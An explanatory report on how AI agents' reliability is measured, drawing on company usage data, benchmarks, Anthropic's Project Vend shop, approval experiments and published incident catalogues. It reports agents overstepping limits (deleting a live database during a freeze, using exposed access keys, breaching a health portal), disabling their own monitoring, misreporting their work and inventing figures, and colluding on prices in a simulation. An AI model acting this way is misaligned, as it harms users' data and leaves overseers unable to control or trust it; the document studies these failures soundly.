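| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Google published a similar chart in October with its Gemini 4 Argon model, covering a single period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam compares both companies' data with benchmark horizons and finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the unadjusted data would give because Naam corrected for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the agents' tools. He reports that the uncertainty in these adjustments hardly affects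 his conclusions.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's two October figures gives a similar answer. If the midpoints of the two bands are taken as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through 46% and 35% crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The match with Naam's adjusted figure is partly luck, since a curve fitted to two points is unreliable and 80% lies far above both. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes for 50% and 13 minutes for 80%. By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict.

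### Why benchmark horizons are so much longer

Naam calculates that benchmarks imply an 80% horizon of roughly 9 hours, 33 times longer than the one at OpenAI, and one of roughly 6 hours, 41 times longer than the one at Google. Naam estimates these benchmark horizons from a model's score on Epoch's index, using a rule of thumb that every five points double the time horizon. If the rule fails for the newest models, some of the gap disappears. Using METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, about 4 hours, would reduce the gaps to 15 and 27 times, although that compares different models.

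Differences in human expertise probably explain a large part of the remaining gaps. METR bases its horizons on the pace of a skilled person who is new to a project, and Naam cites estimates that someone who knows the field could be up to ten times faster. If the companies' human times assume an expert who is ten times faster, the gaps of 33 and 41 times would shrink to about 3 and 4 times. But OpenAI describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take, so the correction could be much smaller than tenfold.

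Vague requests are harder to assess. People at work often make requests before deciding exactly what they want, and Lee points out that their goals may also change along the way. Naam's adjustment was meant to remove the effect of ambiguous requests, but a large gap remained. The interventions in OpenAI's September data suggest that guidance matters, but they don't show whether researchers were clarifying their requests or correcting the agents' mistakes. OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with 35% success on tasks of four to eight hours, because the intern works on well-defined tasks under human direction.

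Broken tools lower agents' success on real work, but Kapoor and colleagues often found similar obstacles in failed benchmark runs. Tool errors can therefore widen the gap between benchmark and real-work success only if they are more common or more damaging in real work. Naam had also already adjusted OpenAI's figure for these errors.

Missing context seems to matter more. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from simulated projects lasting several weeks, with the information scattered across thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Strict grading partly explains that low score, as it did in ShellBench's dinner task, but it can't explain why no model met even half of the criteria on 31 tasks. The benchmark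 doesn't show how the same models would have done if given only the relevant files, so it can't distinguish failures to find the context from failures to use it.

Task selection can push the company figures in either direction. OpenAI warns that some of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. In its September data, growth was particularly notable in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 30% to 70% of the work, overall success rises from 41% to 63% even though the agents haven't improved. But researchers also began delegating longer and more complex tasks, which would hide some real progress. Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes also biases the figures, in a direction that depends on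 how many of those tasks failed.

Expert timing could be the largest single factor, and the published data aren't enough to determine how much the others contribute. An employer can learn more by running its own tests. The shop could take 60 requests that the agent failed and rerun each one in four ways: unchanged, with a clearer instruction, with the missing file attached, and with a faulty tool repaired. The unchanged reruns matter because some requests would pass on a second try anyway. To check the timing, the shop could have an experienced clerk and a new one do the same ten requests and compare their times.

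## Records of agents in operation and of incidents

An agent in daily use keeps producing evidence after trials have ended. Its owners can watch one deployment closely, count events across many deployments in usage logs, or collect reports of things that went wrong. Close observation shows how a failure develops over days or weeks. Logs can measure how often something happens if software can recognise it. An incident report proves that a failure is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

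### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small fridge and some baskets of goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had a starting balance, web search, a note-taking tool, control over prices and a Slack channel where employees could ask for products. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and acted as its wholesalers without telling it.

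Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for dangerous information, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it bought a large number of metal cubes and priced them below cost, which caused its steepest loss. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. After one employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

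On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded an imaginary meeting in which security had explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. An hour-long test would probably have missed it, but one episode in one month is too little data to estimate how often it would happen again.

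Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to inadequate tools and prompts, and suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes what happened when the company upgraded the model to Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and changed the harness:

| Change | What followed |
|---|---|
| Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer | Higher prices and longer waits, but more realistic ones |
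| The inventory tool showed what each item had cost | Less risk of selling at a loss |
| A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits |
| A third agent took over custom clothing and gifts | A decent profit on many of these products |

Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic considers the compulsory research one of the most effective changes. It is less impressed by the chief executive, Cash, which approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. It also made a mistake in a sales report, listing revenue of $2,649.20, a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which is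 about $64 too small.

Nobody can tell how much each change contributed, because the model, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, and employees had also started to tire of haggling. To separate the effects, Anthropic would have needed to run several shops at the same time with one difference between them.

Other failures continued after the upgrade. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius offered somebody a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an employee's unsupported account of a vote and announced that a member of staff was now its chief executive. Better arithmetic wouldn't have prevented any of these failures. An online shop has to expect unsupported claims from its customers too, though probably less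 often than from Anthropic's employees, who were trying to trick the agent for fun.

### The simulated version

Andon Labs built a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, before it stocked a real fridge. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent in the current version runs the business for a simulated year, and a model's score is its average over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and is scored by the final bank balance. The new version includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, partly because of what Andon Labs learned from real machines.

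A simulation can give every model the same year and repeat it, which Project Vend couldn't do. But a high bank balance doesn't show that a model is fit to run a shop, because the model may have behaved badly. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another. The models began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Real shopkeepers who agreed on prices like this could face prosecution.

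The simulation also contains only the problems its designers thought of, which probably didn't include onion contracts. Andon Labs has since let agents run a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists collusion, lying, poor long-term planning and vulnerability to manipulation among the agents' problems. These deployments have been most useful as a source of failures that testers can build into repeatable tests.

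### How long agents run and how often people step in

Usage logs cover far more activity in much less detail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on sessions in Claude Code, where researchers could follow an agent's work from start to finish, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from businesses that build their own agents on Claude. Each sampled call came with its context, but the researchers couldn't join the calls into complete runs. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the records and didn't read them.

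In Claude Code, the median turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat. The rise didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed to it, along with better models.

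New users let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has less reason to interrupt, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges.

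On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The logs can't show whether it asked at the right moments.

Among the sampled tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of all the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test the work and undo mistakes, so a shop that uses an agent to pay refunds can expect a larger share of irreversible actions.

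Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on the contrast between turns of 45 minutes or less and METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. As Anthropic points out, the two figures measure different things, since METR's is the time humans need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Users may also have good reasons to closely supervise an agent that fails half the time.

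### Whether approvals catch anything

Later data from Anthropic cast doubt on how much approvals protect anyone. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. By June, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default on most plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

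A 97% approval rate could mean that people are careless or that nearly all the requests are safe. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

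The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting an employer's database. Even so, the gap is very large, and a clerk who approves hundreds of refunds a day could easily stop reading the requests. The shop would do better to ask for approval only when a payment is unusual.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence because it covers only sessions that the company's safety software flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference could arise even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 20 of them harmful, and the software flags all 20. If it flags 320 manual sessions in total and 830 auto sessions, the harmful shares are 6.3% and 2.4%.

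The programmer and commentator Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything. But he wants more independent confirmation, especially for prompt injection, and notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a malicious package when the installation looks like a normal step in running a project's tests. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

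### How much freedom firms allow

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes how different companies build their agents, which logs from one provider can't show. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, of whom 86 had one in production or a pilot. The researchers collected the data between April and November 2025.

Most of these companies limited their agents' autonomy. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had set out the sequence of work in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals, for example, always checks the patient's coverage, then the medical need, then the risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict checks on all output.

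People also did most of the checking. Experts or users reviewed the output of 74% of deployed agents, and 15 of the 20 teams had no formal benchmark. Several teams limited the damage their agents could do instead of trying to make the agents perfect. One team gave its agent read-only access to live systems, so it could write a bug report but couldn't attempt a repair.

These percentages are rough. Only 60 people answered the question about steps and 31 the one about checking, so even a random sample would have margins of error of about 12 and 15 percentage points. This sample wasn't random, since many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their survey also predates most of the models discussed here, and companies may now give agents more freedom. The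 reasons people gave for restricting agents, such as slow feedback and a shortage of tests, will probably change more slowly than the percentages.

### What the agent did and what let it happen

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. By his public account, he had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then incorrectly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

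The agent made two errors, the deletion and the false report. But it could delete the records only because Replit's system gave it write access to the live database, and the freeze was just text in a prompt. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. These changes would limit the damage even if a future model misunderstood a freeze in the same way.

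In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the government didn't find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The agent's error was entering a system without authority. OpenAI had left it able to reach the system, and the portal's defences didn't keep it out. The delay before the government found out was a separate failure by people, and it would have mattered much more if the agent had taken or changed many records.

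OpenAI has also published cases from inside the company. In one, on 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) explains that somebody had earlier told the agent not to send messages while it searched Slack, and the agent took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. In another case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent was moving a program to match an existing example. It removed the program's monitor and then told the user that it hadn't.

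Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both interpreted a routine instruction too broadly, as permission to weaken them. But OpenAI had also let them change the monitoring meant to catch their mistakes. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports several more cases in which agents launched software with monitoring off. OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too determined to finish the job, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. It is making the monitors harder to disable, which is useful whatever the cause, and building tests for a tendency to evade them.

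ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that, when a user asked for earnings figures, looked for exposed access keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it invented them. A checker that compared the answer with the source would catch the invented figures but not the unauthorized use of the keys.

IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI found problems its tests had missed by releasing a model to a limited group of its own staff and monitoring it. According to the report, the persistence that let the model work for long periods also gave it more chances to exceed its instructions. OpenAI withdrew the model, turned the incidents into new tests, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and brought the model back with restrictions. A shop could do something similar by limiting a new agent to ten conversations a day before letting it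 handle all of them.

### Who decides what becomes an incident

By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of the latest four "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI warns that its cases don't show how often its models misbehave. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, the company also says the first reports under its new disclosure framework aren't a complete account, and it has admitted some incidents only after outsiders revealed them.

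One of those involved a German wiki about programming, where agents made more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying it didn't disclose the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Leaving out similar incidents removes the repeated events needed to estimate a rate, though it may be a reasonable way to decide what is newsworthy. OpenAI has since agreed that it needed clearer standards. Its new framework lets any employee flag a case and ask for publication, but the company still makes the final decision. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that current US transparency laws wouldn't cover these events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

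Catalogues built by outsiders have the same gaps. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 24 from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from OpenAI. This sevenfold difference may only reflect how much each company published, not how often its models misbehave. Another 18 cases come from METR's own tests, where it picked the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

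The catalogue is still useful for learning what agents do. In 25 of the cases, an agent both exceeded its authority and tried to conceal something. METR found none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and inferred that routine monitoring could have caught them all. The cases OpenAI reported in October make this finding less reassuring, because those agents did disable monitoring.

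### Why a count is not a rate

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the number of opportunities for the incident to happen. If one agent sends 12 refunds to the wrong person in a million conversations and another sends 3 in 100,000, the first has four times as many incidents but less than half the rate (12 per million compared with 30).

Published counts also depend on detection and reporting. The expected number of published incidents is

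N = E × r × d × q

where E is the exposure, r is the true rate of incidents, d is the share that somebody notices, and q is the share of those that somebody publishes. Companies rarely disclose E, and usually nobody knows d, so a change in N can't by itself reveal a change in r.

The number of reported incidents depends on how much people use agents and how often they post what they see, as well as on how the agents behave. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 conversations shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour, and the number rose fivefold in six months. If the use of agents had doubled and people had posted 25% of the cases they saw instead of 10%, the count would have risen fivefold with no change in the agents. Cases did grow faster than general discussion of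 AI misbehaviour, which makes it less likely that the rise merely reflects growing interest. But that comparison doesn't correct for increased use of agents or for the harder jobs people were giving them.

The shop can avoid this problem by recording exposure from the first day. Suppose its agent handles 12,000 conversations in a month, 600 of them about gift orders, and sends six credits to the wrong person, all on gift orders. The overall rate is 0.05%, but the rate for gift orders is 1%, and the owners need the second figure to see where to act. They could estimate d by having somebody check a random sample of the conversations that nobody complained about.

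### Waymo's record

Driverless cars, though not language models in a harness, have exposure data that other agents lack. Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, and injury crashes are hard to hide. In an analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026, Waymo counted more than 270 million driverless miles up to June and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

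The company did this analysis itself, and the result depends on which drivers and roads it treats as comparable. Still, anybody can question those choices because the calculation has a numerator and a denominator. It would also take a large error to explain an 82% difference. The same mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. US drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 270 million miles of average driving would produce only about three.

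An agent with a good average record can also still fail in new ways. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, while its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Most of the 270 million miles provide little evidence of how the cars handle freeway closures, because that depends on how many closures they have encountered. Even 300 closures handled without a mistake would only put the failure rate below about 1%, by the 3/n rule.

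Waymo says these events caused no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't change its injury statistics. California could still act on them because people saw the cars in the wrong place. The shop would need a similar record of near misses, such as refunds its payment system blocked, because a count of money lost would leave them out.

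## Where agents can be relied on and where they cannot

Many agents, unlike Waymo's cars, make mistakes where nobody is looking. An owner deciding how far to rely on an agent therefore has to consider the kind of work it does as well as its success rate. Six features of the work seem to matter most.

A quick and dependable way to check results helps most in making an agent safe to rely on. A programmer who can test a repair in a minute loses little when the agent gets it wrong, as long as the test covers what matters. METR's judgment tasks had no such check, and agents did much worse on them. It also helps if attempts are easy to repeat and undo, which is true of draft replies but not of refunds.

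Agents do better when the request states every requirement. Rystrøm and colleagues list clear documentation, consistent structure and repetition as features that make public-sector tasks easier to automate. Even a precise request can depend on unstated context, such as an exception a manager agreed to by email, and agents often miss that context.

Ordinary success rates are a poor guide to an agent's reliability when other people or agents interfere. Errors can also build up over a long job if nothing catches them. Checks along the way help by dividing the job into shorter ones.

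### Mathematics with machine-checked proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of established mathematics, certified the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

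Lean rejects any false step in the proof, whoever wrote it, so errors can't build up unnoticed. Without that check, such a long proof would be a poor task for an AI, because one false step could ruin the whole argument. Alpöge acknowledges that he published the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, but other people can still rely on the proof because Lean has checked it.

Checking proofs with Lean also has limits. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in the file. That statement might differ from the famous conjecture, or the file might assume something it should have proved. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute and Hernández (2025) also raise the possibility of tricking Lean into accepting a false proof.

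The people who checked Alpöge's proof dealt with each of these dangers. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that they used two independent comparison tools to confirm that his statement matched the definition already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Others ran several independent proof checkers on an exported copy, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't affect the result. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

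Testers in other fields can copy parts of this arrangement. Success was defined before the work began, and the checkers didn't depend on a single program. The shop could come closest to this by comparing each refund with the payment system's records.

The proof doesn't show how often AI succeeds in mathematics. Alpöge guided the work, and menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that the proof doesn't show that the public version of Claude could have solved the problem alone. Mathematicians can tolerate a low success rate, though, because a failed attempt uses little beyond time and computing. Lean also can't make a proof easy to understand. Alpöge now wants to simplify and explain his, which is a much more open-ended task.

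### Operating computers and websites

Agents are now good at short computer tasks. On the original OSWorld benchmark, where a typical task takes a person about two minutes, the best agent succeeded 90.2% of the time by August, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

Longer jobs are much harder. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues, introduces 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim by following a guide, matching receipts to bank charges and finding an employee's details in an old report. A new email may change the task halfway through. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints, so agents can earn partial credit.

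In June, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of these tasks. By early December, Claude Opus 5 led Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, fully completing 44.3% with an average partial score of 77.7%. Those two scores imply that it earned about 60% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. Many of its failures therefore leave a good deal of work still to do, and somebody first has to find out which parts are missing.

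Some higher published scores probably measure something easier than completing whole tasks. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 65.7% on the tasks that can run offline. On the public leaderboard, Sol has a partial score of 62.7% but completes only 27.3% of tasks, so OpenAI's figures are probably partial scores too.

Yuan and colleagues found that completion rates fell steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model in the comparison completed a task longer than 163 minutes. Even among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents. One website had a moving pop-up, and agents that worked from screenshots kept clicking where the close button had been.

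The agents could usually click, type and write code well enough. They failed because they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking, or didn't check their work. They spent under 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

Agents also did damage that a check of the finished task could miss. One published a project's code with a secret access key still in it. Another filled a computer's disk by downloading 372 MB of audio when about 398 MB was free. In about a third of 216 runs, the agent bypassed the interface a person would have used. These agents are older than today's best, but an owner should still give an agent a limited account and require approval for anything it can't undo.

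### Customer service

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the latest successor to Yao and colleagues' τ-bench, adds the company documents that a real clerk would have to consult. It is set in an imaginary bank with 698 documents and 97 tasks. Each task requires about 19 documents on average, and the agent can discover some of its tools only by reading about them.

In March, the best agent succeeded on 25.5% of single attempts, and no agent succeeded four times out of four on more than 13.4% of tasks. Even with exactly the right documents, the best agent succeeded on only 39.7% of single attempts. So agents had trouble applying the rules as well as finding them.

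Of the errors that Shi and colleagues highlight, the most common was searching badly or making assumptions when a request was vague, which accounted for about 23% of failures. When a customer asked which account had the best referral bonus, many agents assumed that she meant credit cards. About 5% of failures came from doing things in the wrong order. The bank automatically refuses a higher credit limit while a customer has a dispute pending, but many agents filed the dispute first because the customer had asked for it first. In about 4%, the agent accepted something it should have checked, such as a customer's claim that the bank had approved her disputes.

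Scores have since doubled. Qwen3.8 Max led Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* at the start of December, with 51.3%. The newest models may be missing from that ranking, because Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its main index in September. The Code reports that Artificial Analysis switched to a version of AutomationBench, which covers business tasks in simulated apps such as Gmail and Slack. The leading scores on AutomationBench are similar, with 53.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

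A shop's routine refunds are much simpler than these banking tasks, so its agent could do far better than 51%. An agent that answers the phone would need separate tests. *τ-Voice* reports success rates of 26% to 38% for voice agents facing background noise and varied accents, less than half the rate agents achieved in text.

Real customers also push back, as employees did with Claudius in Anthropic's office shop. Requiring Claudius to research prices helped, which suggests that a shop should put its most important rules into fixed procedures rather than rely on the agent's judgment of each customer.

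### Finding and fixing software vulnerabilities

In testing, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI offers the model only to approved security customers.

Finding security flaws suits agents because they can attack a private copy of a program as many times as needed. Many flaws are also easy to confirm, since a tester can rerun the attack and see whether the program crashes or leaks data. But the count of 81 leaves out how many false alarms the model raised and how many flaws it missed, so a developer whose agent finds nothing can't conclude that the program is safe.

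Repairs are harder to check. Automated tests help people catch bad ones, but a patch has to block every form of the attack, including ones nobody has tried, without breaking anything else. The closest evidence comes from ordinary code repair, where METR's maintainers would have rejected about half the patches that passed automated tests. The models that wrote those patches are now old, but agents still struggle with hard repairs. On SWE-bench CLI, which tests changes that span several files, the best score listed by Snorkel AI is 16.6%.

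Agents that look for weaknesses may also attack the wrong target, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so they need a well-isolated environment.

The table brings together the evidence for all four kinds of work, with finding and fixing vulnerabilities in separate rows:

| Kind of work | Evidence | Typical failure | Supervision the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked mathematics | A certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no success rate | Proving the wrong statement or adding an assumption | Software checks every step; a person checks the statement and axioms |
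| Operating computers | 44.3% of long tasks fully completed | Losing a requirement or missing an update | Limited account; a person approves irreversible steps and checks the result |
| Customer service | 51.3% on difficult banking tasks | Assuming instead of asking or checking | Fixed payment rules; staff handle the kinds of request that the agent's profile shows to be weak |
| Finding vulnerabilities | 81 serious flaws in Firefox; false alarms unknown | Missed flaws; attacks on the wrong target | Isolated environment; somebody reproduces each flaw |
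| Fixing vulnerabilities | Only indirect evidence, from ordinary code repair | A patch that passes tests but is incomplete or breaks something | A developer reviews every patch |

### What a failure costs

A success rate of 90% may be excellent or ruinous, depending on what happens in the other 10% of cases. All the numbers in the following example are invented. A shop gains $20 whenever its agent settles a request correctly and loses $500 whenever a failure goes unnoticed. Let p be the success rate, V the value of a success, L the loss from an undetected failure, c the cost of a check and d the share of failures it catches. The average gain per request is

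gain = pV − c − (1 − p)(1 − d)L

Without a check, the shop earns 0.9 × $20 = $18 and loses 0.1 × $500 = $50, for an average net loss of $32 per request. A $5 check that catches 95% of failures reduces the expected loss from $50 to $2.50, so the shop gains $18 − $5 − $2.50 = $10.50 per request. This assumes that a caught failure costs nothing more and that the check never blocks a correct refund. If it blocked 10% of correct refunds, the gain would fall to $8.70.

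| Change | Success rate | Check | Loss per undetected failure | Gain per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | None | $500 | −$32.00 |
| Add a good check | 90% | $5, catches 95% | $500 | $10.50 |
| Add a poor check | 90% | $5, catches 13.6% | $500 | −$30.20 |
| Use a better agent | 95% | None | $500 | −$6.00 |
| Use a much better agent | 99% | None | $500 | $14.80 |
| Much better agent and good check | 99% | $5, catches 95% | $500 | $14.55 |
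| Lower the payment limit | 90% | None | $100 | $8.00 |

In this example, halving the agent's failures helps less than adding a good check. To match the good check's $10.50, an unchecked agent would have to cut its failures from 100 to about 18 per 1,000 requests (a 98.2% success rate). The poor check, based on the share of dangerous commands that people refused in Anthropic's approval experiment, hardly helps.

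A better agent matters more when mistakes are hard to spot. If a $5 review of research reports caught only 20% of failures, the success rate would have to exceed 96.4% for the reports to make money. Checking can also cost more than it saves. At a 90% success rate, the good check pays for itself only if an undetected failure costs more than about $53. At 99%, it doesn't pay for itself even if a failure costs $500, although an owner who couldn't survive a rare large loss might still want it.

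The average also hides differences between types of request that a profile would reveal. Suppose that 81% of requests are plain returns, which the agent handles correctly 97% of the time, and the rest are voucher orders, which it handles correctly 60% of the time. Overall success is still about 90%. With the good check, the shop gains an average of $13.65 on each plain return but loses an average of $3 on each voucher order. It should therefore send voucher orders to its staff if that would lose less than $3 per order.

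The profile needn't be very precise to support the main decision. If the 90% comes from 200 independent requests, the true rate is probably between 86% and 94%. Anywhere in that range, unattended use loses at least $11 per request and checked use gains at least $8. The estimate of the $500 loss is probably less reliable, so it would help the owners to look up what past mistakes have cost them.

### Whether the gap will close

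Agents are better at work that somebody can check quickly than at open-ended work, and it isn't clear how long this gap will last. Better models might close it. Within nine months, agents roughly doubled their scores on long computer tasks and banking requests, both of which depend heavily on context that the request leaves out. Models also improved somewhat on METR's judgment tasks within a year. Developers can also make open-ended work easier to check by writing detailed criteria or training models to judge it.

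The opposing view is that open-ended work lacks a reliable signal to train on. Expert judgment is slow and inconsistent, and AI judges can be far too generous, as they were with the freelance projects. A model trained to satisfy such a judge may learn to produce work that only looks good. Models also preferred their own output in Epoch AI's trial, and that bias could make the problem worse. Better training also can't supply facts that exist only in a colleague's memory.

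The doubled scores are weaker evidence for the optimistic view than they seem. Programs score most of the results on both benchmarks, so the gains show progress at finding and using hidden information, not at judging whether a research question is worth asking. METR's result is more direct evidence about judgment, but it comes from very few tasks.

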